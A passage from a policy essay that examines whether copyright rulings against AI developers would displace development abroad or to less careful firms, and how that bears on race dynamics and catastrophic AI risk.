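The legal reach of the EU's rule is also less certain than Recital 106 suggests. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself. And copyright is territorial, so each country's law normally covers only copying within its borders. Alexander Bibi, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, thinks that if a model is trained outside the EU, European rights holders can license only its output. The EU's highest court had a chance to clarify this in the Hungarian case against Google. But its adviser recommended rejecting the two questions about training as inadmissible,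 partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the Hungarian company's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

Market access gives a government much less influence over a developer that keeps its best model for internal use, since no sale depends on following the rules. Restricting market access also works poorly against developers that publish their weights, as Italy's ban on DeepSeek showed.

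### Whether Chinese developers would catch up

A competitor can take the lead even if no developer relocates, and this is a more realistic danger than an exodus. Chinese developers already have researchers, data centers and a large home market. According to Epoch AI, their models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and the best were still some months behind in late 2026. American companies may also have stronger unreleased models, in which case comparing public models understates the gap.

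Suppose a copyright ruling delayed every American developer by two months and did not affect Chinese ones. The American lead would shrink from seven months to five, and the world would reach the next level of capability two months late. If the delay were nine months, as in the Northgate example, a Chinese developer would reach that level first, seven months after an American one would have without the ruling. The delay to the frontier is therefore the shorter of the delay to the leader and the gap to the nearest unaffected competitor. A ruling severe enough to end the American lead would also delay frontier AI by months, which OpenAI's argument leaves out.

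The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace without an American leader, but they might slow down. Competitors copy methods that a leader has shown to work, and they can train on its models' answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. If the leaders released weaker models, their followers would have less to learn from. But a long delay in the United States would also give Chinese developers time to get more chips.

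A shortage of data does not seem to be holding Chinese developers back. DeepSeek has used pirated text, and Hwang and Levine describe a government eager to supply more, yet the seven-month gap with American developers remained. American export controls on advanced chips are a more likely cause. American developers have also used pirated books, so practice in the two countries has differed less than the law has. To close the gap, a ruling would have to set American companies back far more than the small losses in the training experiments suggest it would. That could happen if larger models depend much more heavily on restricted text.

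Some of those making the argument have a clear interest in it. OpenAI is a defendant, and Hwang is the general counsel of Substack, a publishing platform, though he disagrees with many publishers. Their interest doesn't make them wrong, but a company that expects to lose its lead has good reason to tell investors, and no frontier developer has announced that it expects a copyright ruling to put it behind China.

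### Displacement between firms in the same country

A strict rule can also shift development from careful companies to careless ones. If one developer leaves out every site that objects while a competitor takes everything and hides its sources, the rule burdens only the careful developer. That developer may also attract more lawsuits if it discloses its data, since authors cannot easily sue over copying they don't know about.

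Developers already differ in what they will promise. In 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with the AI Act, with chapters on copyright, transparency and safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, objecting to the copyright terms. The Act still binds Meta and xAI, but they have not made the code's more detailed commitments on web crawling.

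How copyright penalties affect catastrophic risk depends largely on whether companies that are careless about copyright are also careless about safety. The record is mixed. Anthropic, which was founded with a focus on safety, paid the largest copyright settlement in AI after downloading millions of pirated books. A copyright penalty can therefore fall on a company that spends more than its competitors on safety. The settlement was too small to change which company leads, but a much larger award against one developer would help its closest competitors, whatever their safety record. If license fees shut out smaller firms, a safety regulator would have fewer companies to watch.

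### When governments relax the law

If a claim does begin to slow American AI, companies could ask lawmakers to remove it. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025), law professor Sag told the White House that the government "must be ready to act" if courts rejected fair use for training. Hwang and Levine want Congress or the courts to confirm that training on publicly available data is legal.

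In the policy framework it published in March 2026, the Trump administration said it believed that training AI models on copyrighted material was lawful, but it acknowledged the arguments against that view and asked Congress not to interfere while the courts decided. It invited Congress to consider letting creators negotiate payment collectively, as long as the law did not specify when developers need a license. It also asked Congress to monitor how copyright law develops and consider whether further legislation is needed.

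The framework therefore lets the government support the developers in court first and legislate later if needed. Rights holders have little to gain politically from a complete victory, because it would strengthen the case for legislating against them. They may do better by accepting a license fee that developers can afford. This is a serious problem for people hoping for an indirect brake, since the government is most likely to remove the claims that would delay development the most.

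Congress has protected defendants in this way before, also mainly on national security grounds. In 2008, after dozens of suits accused telephone companies of helping the government with illegal surveillance, Congress gave the companies immunity for what they had already done, and a judge dismissed the suits the following year.

But a change in the law is far from certain. Britain dropped its plan for a looser rule after creators objected, and American creators have allies in both parties. In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed letting people sue companies that train on their work or personal data without consent. A divided Congress might take years to overturn a ruling, and developers would have to comply with it until then unless a higher court suspended it during an appeal.

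A government can also remove the brake while still paying creators. The Indian committee's plan would guarantee creators royalties but take away their right to refuse, so no publisher could hold up a training run. Europe is considering a milder change to privacy law that would write legitimate interest into the GDPR as a ground for training AI. Japan and Singapore loosened their copyright laws before the current wave of suits began, so they were not responding to those suits.

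### What displacement would mean for catastrophic risk

A developer that moved its pretraining abroad but kept the same staff and safety practices would pose about the same risk. The move might delay its next model by a few months. It could also make the developer harder to supervise if the new country had no safety law or no officials able to inspect a training run. California can require a company that does business in the state to publish safety plans, but its officials would have more trouble checking what happens in a foreign data center.

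A smaller American lead could matter more. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of an AI race in which each team can go faster by taking less care. In the model, adding teams or making them more hostile to each other can increase the risk of disaster. A company with a comfortable lead can stop to fix a safety problem and still finish first. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 used only a small part of a seven-month lead, but it would use half of a four-week lead. On this view, a copyright ruling that slowed only American companies would use up time they might later need for a deliberate pause.

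The model does not show that American developers would use a lead that way. Their closest competitors are one another. When OpenAI paused, Anthropic saw no need to do the same, and a larger lead over China would not have changed OpenAI's position relative to Anthropic. A copyright ruling that bound all American developers equally would at least not make that domestic race worse.

Other researchers think the race with China is overstated. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in 2025 that there was little evidence of China's government racing to build superintelligence, and that claims of a race could bring one about. If American and Chinese companies each skip safety work because they expect the other side to, they end up in a race that neither had to start. A slower American industry might then make it easier for the two governments to agree on limits, provided that China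 did not try to take advantage of the delay.

These views differ partly over what would cause a catastrophe. Someone who mainly fears that a hostile government will use powerful AI has a strong reason to protect the American lead. Someone who thinks no one yet knows how to control such a system has much less reason to care which country builds it first. That person would value a seven-month delay even if a Chinese company then took the lead, but should still worry if the new leader had weaker safeguards or less time to test its models.

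Copyright law is a poor tool for choosing between these dangers. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the EU's highest court in the Google case, notes that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's consequences. A judge ruling on the New York Times's claim can decide what OpenAI owes the newspaper, but cannot require a Chinese developer to slow down as well.
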